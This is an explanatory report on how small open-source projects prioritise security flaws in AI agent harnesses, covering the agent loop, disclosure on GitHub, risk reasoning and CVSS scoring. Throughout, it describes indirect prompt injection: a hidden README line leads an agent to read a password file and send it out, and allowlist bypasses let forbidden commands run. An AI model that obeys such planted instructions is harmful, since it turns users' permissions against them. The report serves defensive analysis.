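# How small open-source AI projects prioritize security flaws in agent harnesses

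## Agent harnesses, hijacking and how a vulnerability report is handled

An agent harness is the program around a language model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. The model by itself only produces text, and the harness lets it edit files, run commands, browse the web or send messages. People usually call the combination an agent. Many harnesses are open-source projects, with code that anyone may read and reuse, and often only a few people maintain them. These maintainers, who can accept changes and publish releases, also receive reports of security flaws and decide which to fix first.

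Small projects often decide informally which security flaws to fix first. It is unclear how well this works for agent hijacks, attacks that make an agent use its tools and permissions for the attacker. A maintainer who goes mostly by how likely an attack seems could give hijacks less weight than their expected harm warrants. A hijack may look unlikely on any given day, but one successful attack can harm many people, machines and systems (the extent of that harm is its blast radius).

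### One request through a harness

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal (2026)* separates setting up an agent from running it. The harness covers everything after the first prompt, including tool calls, safety checks and management of the context, the text the model receives.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good example because its code is open and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the loop in detail. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. Before calling the model, Codex assembles a longer prompt containing definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of the sandbox (limits on which files and network connections a command may use), the user's own standing instructions and the name of the current folder, followed by the request.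 Each message has a role, and the roles rank, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant.

The model then returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns a final message. *Agents' Last Exam (2026)* describes the same loop, at a coarse level, in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people can control through chat apps.

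The harness checks permissions before it executes a command that the model proposes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness (2026)* sorts actions into those that the harness allows automatically, those that need the user's approval and those that it prohibits. *Code as Agent Harness (2026)* notes that a harness may also validate the arguments of a call or apply further policy rules. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), OpenClaw's harness compares the text of a command with a list of allowed commands, checks whether the user has approved it, and then executes it. The command runs either inside a container, which isolates it, or directly on the user's machine with full access to its files and programs.

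A written instruction such as "never delete files" only adds text to the prompt. The model may not follow it, so it is not a permission check. Real checks can have gaps too. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that ships with Codex, and that tools a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for outside tools, have to supply their own guardrails.

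Untrusted text can enter at almost every turn of this loop. The README may come from a stranger's repository (a project's store of code). The prompt also takes in web pages, chat messages, output from other tools, memories saved from earlier sessions, and skills, which are instruction files that third parties publish to extend an agent. OpenClaw gives an installed skill the same trust as its operator. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps how data moves through OpenClaw and identifies three main trust boundaries, points where the software ought to stop less trusted input from gaining more power. They lie where user input enters the core of the program, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts the network. Little contains a mistake behind these boundaries, because every component runs with the agent's full privileges.

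### Why the model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Suppose the README contains a hidden line, invisible on the displayed page, with an instruction to upload the user's passwords. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a file, web page, issue or message.

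Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solve that problem because the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with fewer privileges can induce it to use the privileges it holds.

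Developers label the text in a prompt by source and train models to respect the labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* rates labels and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical web text under different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability, both under the correct labels and when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success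 rate rose from 2% where this confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that nothing inside the model can guarantee this as long as trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations. One step of the proof concerns an ideal detector that tries to tell, from a representation alone, whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

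P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal detector errs 1% of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "the" has the same starting representation in a README as in a system prompt. For the later internal states that actually determine a tool call, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not derive it, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption look reasonable.

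The theorem rules out a guaranteed defence, but it does not give an attack rate, and a very good defence would still be possible if the overlap were tiny. It also does not apply to designs in which something outside the model, such as the harness, authorizes tool calls.

Attack success rates have fallen. The six models in the main attack tests by Ye and colleagues date from 2025. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) reports a more recent test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. However, a benchmark figure may not hold against a determined expert. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have an attack on Claude Code's automatic mode that works 80% of the time. Harness maintainers also often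 do not choose the model. OpenClaw lets its users substitute a locally hosted one, so its maintainers cannot count on users having the most resistant models.

### Flaws in the code, and hijacks without one

Many security flaws in a harness don't involve the model. For example, a harness might accept commands over the network from anyone who connects because a programmer forgot the login check. An attacker can exploit this without prompt injection, and the conventional fix is to add the check. Zhang and colleagues classify this flaw under authentication and authorization. Their other four categories are prompt handling, tool and skill execution, permission and isolation, and network communication. They regard these weaknesses as ordinary software faults, except that a harness has access to the shell, files and stored credentials, so a missing check can lead directly to a privileged action.

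Two disclosures from September 2026 concerned flaws in coding agents. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) summarised eight flaws that Manifold Security had found in seven agents. Settings inside a project folder could make the harness run an attacker's command outside the sandbox, with no approval prompt. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) covered a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let a repository's owner swap malicious code into a plugin even when users had pinned it to a specific version.

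The README attack can also work differently. Suppose the agent is allowed to read files and make web requests, both of which it needs for everyday work. The injected line leads the model to read the password file and then send its contents to the attacker. Each call passes the permission check, which works as its programmer intended. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported such a case, in which hidden text on Microsoft's platform for managing software projects could steer coding agents to sensitive data using the developer's permissions. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the harness has no way to tell such calls from the ones its operator wanted.

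A hijack can also break a trust boundary. For example, a user may have allowed only a short list of harmless commands, but the injected text leads the model to propose a forbidden command in a form that the harness classifies as harmless. Suwansathit and colleagues document several independent ways to bypass OpenClaw's allowlist, which tried to identify commands from their text alone. This is a defect in the harness, and repairing it restores the limit that the user set, even if the injection still works.

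How a maintainer handles a vulnerability report depends heavily on whether the code has a defect. A missing login check is a defect with an obvious fix, but a hijack through permitted functions may involve no faulty code and have no obvious fix. Maintainers can remove a tool, ask for approval more often, or cut the agent's privileges whenever it processes text from outsiders, an idea that David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. All of these make the agent less convenient, and a maintainer may reasonably reply that the user granted the permissions or that the model is at fault. Such a report could therefore be given low priority or not be treated as a vulnerability at all. The harm is no smaller when there is no bug, however, and David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

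### From private report to advisory

Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and when to act on it. It is normally part of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. A large company can divide this work between security analysts, programmers and release managers. In a project with one to five maintainers, the maintainers may be the whole vulnerability team, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. OpenSSF acknowledges that most small and medium-sized projects have no trained security specialists. It also recommends that at least two people have permission to create advisories, which is impossible in a project with only one maintainer.

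Suppose a researcher wants to report the README attack to a project with two maintainers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researcher can report it privately through the site only if the repository's owners have switched that feature on, according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. If they haven't, and the project has no security policy either, GitHub expects that the researcher will probably try email, though someone may instead post the details in a public issue, where attackers can read them too. If the feature is on, the report appears under the status "Triage". According to GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*, the repository's administrators are notified only if they have notifications enabled and either watch the repository or subscribe to its security alerts, so a report can wait because nobody has seen it.

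One of the two maintainers now has to check the report. Confirming a missing login check only requires connecting without a password. The README attack takes more work to confirm, because a model's output varies from run to run and the attack may not work at all on a different model. The maintainer also has to decide whether the attack is out of scope, meaning that the project's policy excludes it from what counts as a vulnerability. On GitHub, the maintainer can then accept the report as a draft advisory, ask the researcher for more information or close it.

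Once a maintainer accepts a report, it needs a severity rating, often under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a place in the queue. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* covers the steps from private report to fix, identifier and publication. Maintainers decide for themselves which accepted reports to handle first, and they must also fit security work around ordinary bugs and feature requests. The person who rates the severity may well be the person who wrote the code and will have to fix it in their free time.

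The same two people then write the fix, sometimes with the researcher's help. GitHub offers a temporary private copy of the code where they can work without revealing the flaw to attackers. OpenSSF notes that the project's automated tests do not run there and that few people can review the change, so a fix may be incomplete or break something else. When the fix is ready, the maintainers publish a new release and, ideally at the same time, a security advisory.

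A security advisory is the public record of a vulnerability. On GitHub it has a GHSA number and lists the affected package, the affected versions and a severity level. It often also has a CVE number, an identifier from the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. GitHub can assign CVE numbers and usually reviews requests for them within 72 hours, according to its *Repository security advisories*. After publication, GitHub reviews the advisory, adds it to a public database and may send automatic alerts to projects that use the affected package. If the advisory lists no fixed version, users get a warning but have no safe version to move to, which is awkward for a maintainer dealing with a hijack when there is no code to repair.

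Most advisories also include a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of software weakness. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention language-model components and found that these labels describe the defect in the code but not the model's part in the attack. For instance, an advisory for the package spacy-llm is correctly labelled as code injection, but the label doesn't show that an attack would run through prompt templates and model-generated text. Reports that maintainers close as out of scope usually produce no advisory.

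### What makes a project small

Because maintainers handle nearly every stage, a project's size is more usefully measured by the people and money it has for security than by its number of users. A typical small project has one to five maintainers, nobody paid to handle security reports and no budget for outside review. The number of users affects the blast radius, or how widely a flaw could do harm. A harness with two volunteer maintainers and a hundred thousand users is a small project with a large blast radius, but a definition based on users would class it as large and hide how few people it has to handle reports.

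Small open-source AI projects leave few records, so much of the available evidence comes from OpenClaw and Cline, neither of which fits that description well. OpenClaw has volunteer roots and first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Suwansathit and colleagues count more than 200,000 GitHub stars, which are users' bookmarks, within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Many security researchers examined it before it had a mature process for handling their reports, and hundreds of advisories followed. An ordinary two-person harness will rarely get that much scrutiny. Cline, a coding agent, belongs to a startup, which has a commercial reason to protect its users and more money to do it with than most volunteers. Smaller projects may handle reports worse than a company does, but they probably also receive fewer, which makes prioritizing them easier.

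## What it would mean to underweight a rare, severe risk

Even a project that receives only a handful of reports has to rank them. One way to judge whether it ranks agent hijacks too low is to compare its ranking with one based on expected loss, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm the attack would do. For example, a flaw with a 10% yearly chance of costing users $50,000 has an expected loss of $5,000 a year.

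Maintainers also have to consider how much of that loss they can remove and how long the work will take. Since they are usually short of hours, a sensible measure is the expected loss removed per hour of work:

value per hour = (p × h × r) / t

Here p is the yearly probability of an attack, h is the harm in dollars, r is the share of the expected loss that the work removes, and t is the number of hours the work takes. A project underweights a flaw if it ranks the flaw lower than this measure would.

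### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Flaw A is a missing login check with a 30% yearly chance of harming 20 machines. Hijack B has a 1% yearly chance of harming 4,000 machines. Each harmed machine costs its owner $1,000.

| Work | Yearly chance of attack | Harm | Expected loss removed | Hours | Removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaw A | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | 4 | $1,500 |
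| Fix hijack B completely | 1% | $4,000,000 | $40,000 | 40 | $1,000 |
| Contain hijack B | 1% | $4,000,000 | $32,000 | 1 | $32,000 |

Leaving aside the containment step for now, B is almost seven times as large a risk as A, but A comes first because it takes a tenth of the time to fix. If the maintainers have four hours a week for security, fixing A first leaves B open for one extra week, at an expected cost of about $770. Fixing B first leaves A open for ten extra weeks, at an expected cost of about $1,150. So maintainers who fix A first are not underweighting B.

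This order depends heavily on the 1% figure. B ranks above A once its probability exceeds 1.5%, and nobody can reliably tell 1% from 1.5% for a kind of attack with so short a history. The maintainers could reasonably choose either order.

The case for containment is much clearer. Suppose the maintainers can spend one hour making the harness ask for approval before it uploads a file, and that this removes 80% of the risk from B. That hour is worth $32,000. Even if B's true probability were only 0.05%, the hour would be worth $1,600, slightly more than an hour spent on A. Containment leaves B with an expected loss of $8,000, so the 40-hour repair is then worth $200 an hour. The maintainers should therefore contain B, fix A, and only then consider repairing B completely.

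Approval prompts also take up users' time. If the 4,000 machines have one user each, an inconvenience valued at $8 per user per year would cancel the whole benefit. A maintainer may therefore be right to reject a containment step because users would hate it.

The hourly measure can mislead when time runs out partway through a job. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes the best option as the one that reduces risk most within the budget. If the maintainers had exactly 40 hours for the year and no way to contain B, fixing B would remove $40,000 of expected loss, but starting with A would leave them too little time to finish B.

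Wall also argues that how bad a risk is depends on how the decision maker values the outcomes, as well as on the outcomes and their probabilities. Expected loss in dollars counts harm to 4,000 people as exactly 4,000 times as bad as harm to one. Someone who thinks a mass compromise is worse than the sum of its individual losses would rank B higher. In that sense, expected loss is a lenient test, and a project that fails it would also fail most stricter ones.

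### What would count as evidence

A project can fix a smaller bug before a hijacking flaw without underweighting the risk of a hijack, as A and B illustrate. A long delay doesn't show underweighting either, since the repair may just be slow.

Many hijacks also have no complete fix. If 40 hours of work removed only half the risk from B, the value of that work would fall to $500 an hour. If the maintainers could do nothing to reduce the risk, work on B would have no value, and B would belong at the bottom of the queue however much harm it could do. It makes more sense to rank possible tasks than flaws, because a flaw with no good repair can still have an excellent containment step.

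The most convincing evidence that maintainers underweighted a rare, severe risk would be that they knew about a low-effort containment step and left it undone while they did work worth far less per hour. That work could include features as well as bug fixes, since both take up the same hours. One would also have to judge the decision by what the maintainers could have known when they made it, because a 1% risk looks obvious after an attack even though most 1% risks never lead to one.

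### Learning from quiet years

Flaw B, with a 1% yearly probability, has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of not occurring in ten project-years, meaning one project for ten years or ten independent projects for one year. For flaw A, the chance is about 3% (0.7¹⁰). A maintainer would need about 69 years to have an even chance of seeing B once. Someone who judges by experience will therefore probably have a fair idea of how often attacks like A occur but no experience of B.

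Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people choose when they learn about rare events from experience. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices drawn from a set of six. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's hidden distribution. These students could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

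In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

Students in the second group clicked a median of 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons. Across all six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem about losing 32 points, all 12 students who had seen the large loss too rarely chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also had more influence on choices. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. If maintainers behave similarly, a security scare from three years ago may have little influence on what they fix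 today.

Researchers have argued about what this result means. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's suggestion that it comes from sampling error, since people who draw small samples tend to see too few rare events. If so, people weigh the evidence they have correctly, and giving a maintainer the correct probability should solve the problem.

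*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets containing more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices based on description and choices based on experience differed by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. Sampling error was the largest cause. In 36% of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. However, the difference persisted in five of the six problems with enough data even when the observed frequencies were close to the true ones. Better information would probably help but might not eliminate the difference.

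The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, it nearly disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other. Deciding whether to fix A or B first is a choice between two gambles, so these experiments give only a weak reason to expect maintainers to get that order wrong. Deciding whether to spend an hour on containment is more like the students' problem, because the maintainer can accept either a small, certain loss of time or a small chance of something much worse. The experiments suggest that people who have seen only quiet years will skip that hour too often.

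These are laboratory choices with small stakes, and participants could gather more experience by clicking again. A maintainer cannot get another ten years of experience on demand, but can read about attacks on other projects.

### When somebody describes the attack

A vulnerability report describes a risk, and people often give rare events more weight than their probabilities warrant when those events are described to them. *Biases in Security Risk Management* (de Wit, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) tested whether security professionals do this too. The study surveyed 69 of them, including physical security managers, IT security managers and consultants, using choices from a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

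In one question, the professionals chose between a certain loss of €5 and a 0.1% chance of losing €5,000. The expected loss is €5 either way, but 68% chose the certain loss, as if buying insurance. In the original study 83% did, so the professionals showed the same tendency more weakly.

Another question is closer to the choice between A and B. Respondents chose between a 1% chance of losing €6,000 and a 2% chance of losing €3,000, which again have equal expected losses. Most of the professionals (73%) preferred the 2% chance, avoiding the rarer, larger loss. When de Wit and colleagues raised the probabilities to 45% and 90%, the preference reversed, and 63% accepted the less likely but larger loss. So when probabilities were low and clearly stated, these professionals tended not to underweight the rare, severe risk. This doesn't fit well with Wall's summary of earlier research, in which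 people treat probabilities between zero and about 5% as if they were zero.

But a report about a hijack rarely includes a probability. It usually describes what an attacker could do, and the maintainer has to guess how often anyone will do it. The maintainer may well learn about the harm from the report and judge the probability from experience, and neither set of experiments reproduces that combination.

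A striking demonstration might also lead maintainers to rank a hijack too high. Wall lists the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, among the sources of error in subjective risk estimates. A video of an agent emailing someone's passwords to a stranger is more memorable than a video of a missing login check.

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on open-source maintainers, although a study could exist in some neighbouring field. The nearest substitute is the survey by de Wit and colleagues, but its respondents mostly protect organisations and do not maintain software for strangers. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, a 2017 review, found 65 studies covering 37 biases and lists biases in decision-making among the least studied. In *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022), 73 professional developers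 and 70 students mostly considered themselves better than average at preventing common vulnerabilities. Such confidence could make developers too relaxed about security in general, but it is no reason to expect them to rank hijacks below other flaws.

### Sorting risks into boxes

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating probabilities and losses. This is a table with levels of probability along one side, levels of harm along the other and a priority in each cell, often shown as green, yellow or red. A maintainer of a small project who mentally sorts reports into likely or unlikely and serious or minor is doing much the same thing, though the project may never draw a table.

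*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) gives a geometric reason for this. When probability and harm are plotted on scales from 0 to 1, all the risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher probability has to go with a lower harm. The borders between the matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and some cells will contain risks both larger and smaller than those in neighbouring cells.

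Cox then set out three requirements for a reasonable matrix. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A gradual increase in both probability and harm should pass through yellow on the way from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour as far as possible, at least at the red and green extremes. Together, these requirements force the entire lowest-probability row to be green, however severe the harm, along with the entire lowest-harm column. In a three-by-three matrix, that leaves four cells, of which only the top right can be red and the other three are yellow.

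Suppose the maintainers use such a matrix for A and B, with three equal bands on each scale and 4,000 machines as the maximum harm. B is green because it is in the lowest-probability row, and A is green because it is in the lowest band for both probability and harm. The matrix therefore gives a $6,000 risk and a $40,000 risk the same rating. It can also rate a flaw with a smaller expected loss as more serious than one with a larger expected loss. A flaw with a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 0.4 is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.3 and a harm of 0.9 is green, with an expected loss of 0.27.

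In this example the rarer, more severe flaw is ranked too low, but the same error can also rank such a flaw too high. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from a US military standard arguably rates the weekly leak as high and the more frequent one as medium, even though the frequent leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

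Cox's most worrying result concerns hazards that become less frequent as they become more severe, which is roughly how one would expect hijacks to compare with everyday bugs. A matrix can then do worse than random ranking. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his construction, a matrix with two rows and two columns in which

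frequency = z − severity

When z = 0.75, the matrix again overrates the rare, severe hazard. It rates a hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 as medium because its severity is high, although its expected loss is 0.035. It rates a hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 as low, although its expected loss is 0.14, four times as large.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on real data on 12 infections and contaminants that can spread through donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's result requires, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. They could reproduce the reversed ranking only by adding artificial data points. However, the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

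In practice, people also often build risk matrices badly. A review summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that most of the papers it examined had coloured the cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. These problems are a good reason to distrust rough sorting, but they don't establish that it underrates hijacks in particular, which depends on where the maintainer draws the lines between categories.

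### Harm that falls on users

When an attacker hijacks an agent, its users may lose files, passwords or money. People who never installed the harness may also be harmed, such as a user's colleagues whose messages the agent can read. The maintainers usually lose much less, partly because common open-source licences, including MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim warranties and limit liability. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the person making the decision.

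An externality does not necessarily change the order in which maintainers fix flaws. If they counted only 1% of their users' losses, fixing A would be worth $15 an hour to them and fixing B $10, so A would still come first. But both fixes would rank lower against work that benefits the maintainers more directly, such as a feature they want for themselves.

The order does change if the maintainers' own costs don't grow with the number of victims. Suppose any successful attack costs them the equivalent of $2,000 in lost time and embarrassment, whether it hits 20 machines or 4,000. Their expected loss is then $600 from A and $20 from B. Fixing A is worth $150 an hour to them, and fixing B completely is worth 50 cents an hour. The one-hour containment step is worth only $16 to them, so it drops behind A, although it would save users $32,000. The maintainers would seriously underweight B even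 if they judged its probability correctly.

This is an extreme case, because maintainers often run their own harness, many care what happens to their users, and a mass compromise could end a project. In the example, the containment step would rank first again if an attack on 4,000 machines cost the maintainers about $19,000, a little over nine times as much as an attack on 20. A company with paying customers could easily lose that much, but a volunteer who can walk away from the project might not.

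## How scoring schemes rate an agent hijack

Maintainers who don't want to estimate probabilities and losses themselves can use a published scoring scheme. To compare the main schemes, suppose a stranger's repository contains a file with a hidden instruction. A developer clones the repository to their computer and asks an agent to explain the code. The agent reads the file, the model proposes the attacker's command, and the harness runs it with the developer's permissions. Someone has published a working demonstration, but nobody has reported a real attack.

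CVSS would give this hijack a severity score from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) would estimate the chance that someone exploits it in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in a recommended action. AIVSS, a newer scheme from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), raises a CVSS score according to what the affected agent can do.

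### Two CVSS scores for one hijack

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, maintains CVSS. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) describes the current version, in which an analyst fills in 11 base metrics. Five describe how the attack works, three describe harm to the vulnerable system, and three describe harm to other systems, which FIRST calls subsequent systems. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

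Some metrics are easy to fill in for this hijack. The attacker doesn't need an account on the developer's machine, so Privileges Required is None. The command can read, change or delete anything the developer can, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings are all High. Attack complexity is Low unless the attacker has to get around a built-in defence, such as a filter for injected instructions.

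Two analysts could reasonably disagree about the rest:

- **Attack vector.** FIRST classes an attack as Local if it relies on tricking a user into opening a malicious document, and a file in a cloned repository is much the same. But OWASP rates a compromised software library as a Network attack because the victim downloads it over the internet, and the developer downloaded this file too.
- **Attack requirements.** This metric is Present if the attack depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control. FIRST's example is a race condition, where the attacker may have to try several times before the timing works out. A model that obeys the hidden instruction only on some runs is arguably similar. If it obeys nearly every time, None is the better choice.
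- **User interaction.** Running an application that calls a malicious program already planted on the machine counts as Passive. Accepting a prompt or a security warning counts as Active. The answer therefore depends on whether the harness asks for approval before running the command.
- **Subsequent systems.** The developer's machine may hold passwords for a company's servers. FIRST tells analysts to count only a reasonable outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. OWASP recommends considering every system that the agent can reach through its tools.

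A cautious analyst might arrive at this set of values, which CVSS calls a vector:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:L/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

It describes a local attack (AV:L) with attack requirements present (AT:P), passive user interaction (UI:P) and no harm to subsequent systems (the three values at the end). A more pessimistic analyst might choose:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H`

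The cautious vector scores 7.3 and the pessimistic one 9.4. The table moves from the first to the second by changing one judgement at a time. The scores are hand calculations from FIRST's rules and published examples, so the official calculator may differ by a tenth of a point.

| Change | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious vector | 7.3 | High |
| Attack vector becomes Network | 7.7 | High |
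| Attack requirements become None | 8.7 | High |
| Harm to subsequent systems becomes High | 9.4 | Critical |

Changing user interaction from Passive to Active in the third row lowers the score only from 8.7 to 8.6, so an approval prompt barely changes the score. If the attack needs no user interaction, perhaps because the agent processes new repositories automatically, the score rises to 9.3.

The steps are uneven because of how FIRST built the scale. It sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare the sets. It then ordered the sets by the experts' answers and spread them over the available scores. A change that moves a vector into another set can change the score a lot, while a change within a set usually moves it by only a few tenths.

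Attack complexity and attack requirements share a group with only two levels. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, raising the complexity lowers a score from 8.7 to 7.7, but then adding an attack requirement doesn't change it. Similarly, the cautious vector would still score 7.3 if the maintainers added an injection filter that attackers had to evade, even though the hijack would be harder to carry out.

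The choice of vector can also change which flaw comes first when a maintainer sorts the queue by CVSS score. A missing login check that gives anyone on the internet full control of a machine scores 9.3. The hijack scores lower than that under the cautious vector and slightly higher under the pessimistic one, so two analysts who both follow the rules can rank the two flaws in opposite orders.

### Severity is only part of risk

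FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, does not present the score as a priority. It also puts financial losses, damage to reputation and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS, so a hijack scores the same in a harness with 50 users as in one with 100,000.

This omission is serious for anyone comparing flaws by expected loss, because a High rating for subsequent systems can mean damage to one colleague's server or to thousands of companies. CVSS has optional metrics for whether an attacker can automate an attack across many targets (Automatable) and how much the attacker gains from each success (Value Density), but neither affects the score.

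The base score also leaves out most evidence about likelihood. Without information about real attacks, the score is calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. According to FIRST's consumer guide, known exploits exist for only 3% to 5% of CVEs. Organisations using the software are supposed to correct this assumption by adding threat metrics, which record whether an exploit exists, and environmental metrics, which describe their own installation. FIRST warns that skipping these steps may lead to poor priorities.

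The division of work makes sense for a company deciding which updates to install first. It is less helpful to a maintainer deciding which flaw to fix first, because users add their information after the maintainer has published the score. The maintainer can check whether an exploit is public but usually can't see how users have configured the harness.

Under FIRST's rules, the base score can leave out even what the maintainer knows about how many users are exposed. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, the analyst has to assume the vulnerable system is in that configuration. Suppose the hijack works only when a user has turned off all approval prompts, and 2% of users have done so. The base score would be the same as if everyone had, so a maintainer who wants to account for the other 98% has to do it outside the base score.

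### What EPSS can estimate

EPSS, which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that a CVE will be exploited. Its statistical model learns from records of past exploitation and from features of each CVE, such as its age, its vendor and whether exploit code is available. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

EPSS scores only published CVEs. A hijack that a researcher has just reported privately has no CVE, and neither does one that a maintainer has closed as out of scope. EPSS gives these flaws no score, which is different from a score of zero. Maintainers normally decide what to fix before they publish a CVE, so the score usually comes too late to help them. It can still help users decide how urgently to install the update.

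A CVE that nobody is known to have exploited still gets an estimate, because the model can extrapolate from CVEs with similar features. That probably works better for a missing login check, which resembles thousands of older flaws, than for an agent hijack. Much of the evidence of exploitation also comes from systems that recognise patterns in network traffic, and an instruction hidden in a repository may leave no such pattern. The training data might therefore not show the attack even if it succeeded.

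To compare EPSS with a yearly probability, one has to convert it. If the chance stays constant and each period is independent:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

Here p is the 30-day probability. In the earlier example, hijack B's invented yearly chance of 1% is about 0.08% over 30 days. Its full repair moved ahead of the login check at a yearly chance of 1.5%, or about 0.12% over 30 days. To settle their order, EPSS would have to distinguish reliably between 0.08% and 0.12%, and it is hard to see how it could do so for a new kind of attack.

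Even a perfect EPSS estimate would cover only the probability that attackers exploit a flaw, so a flaw they use against one machine could have the same score as one they use against a million.

### Walking through an SSVC tree

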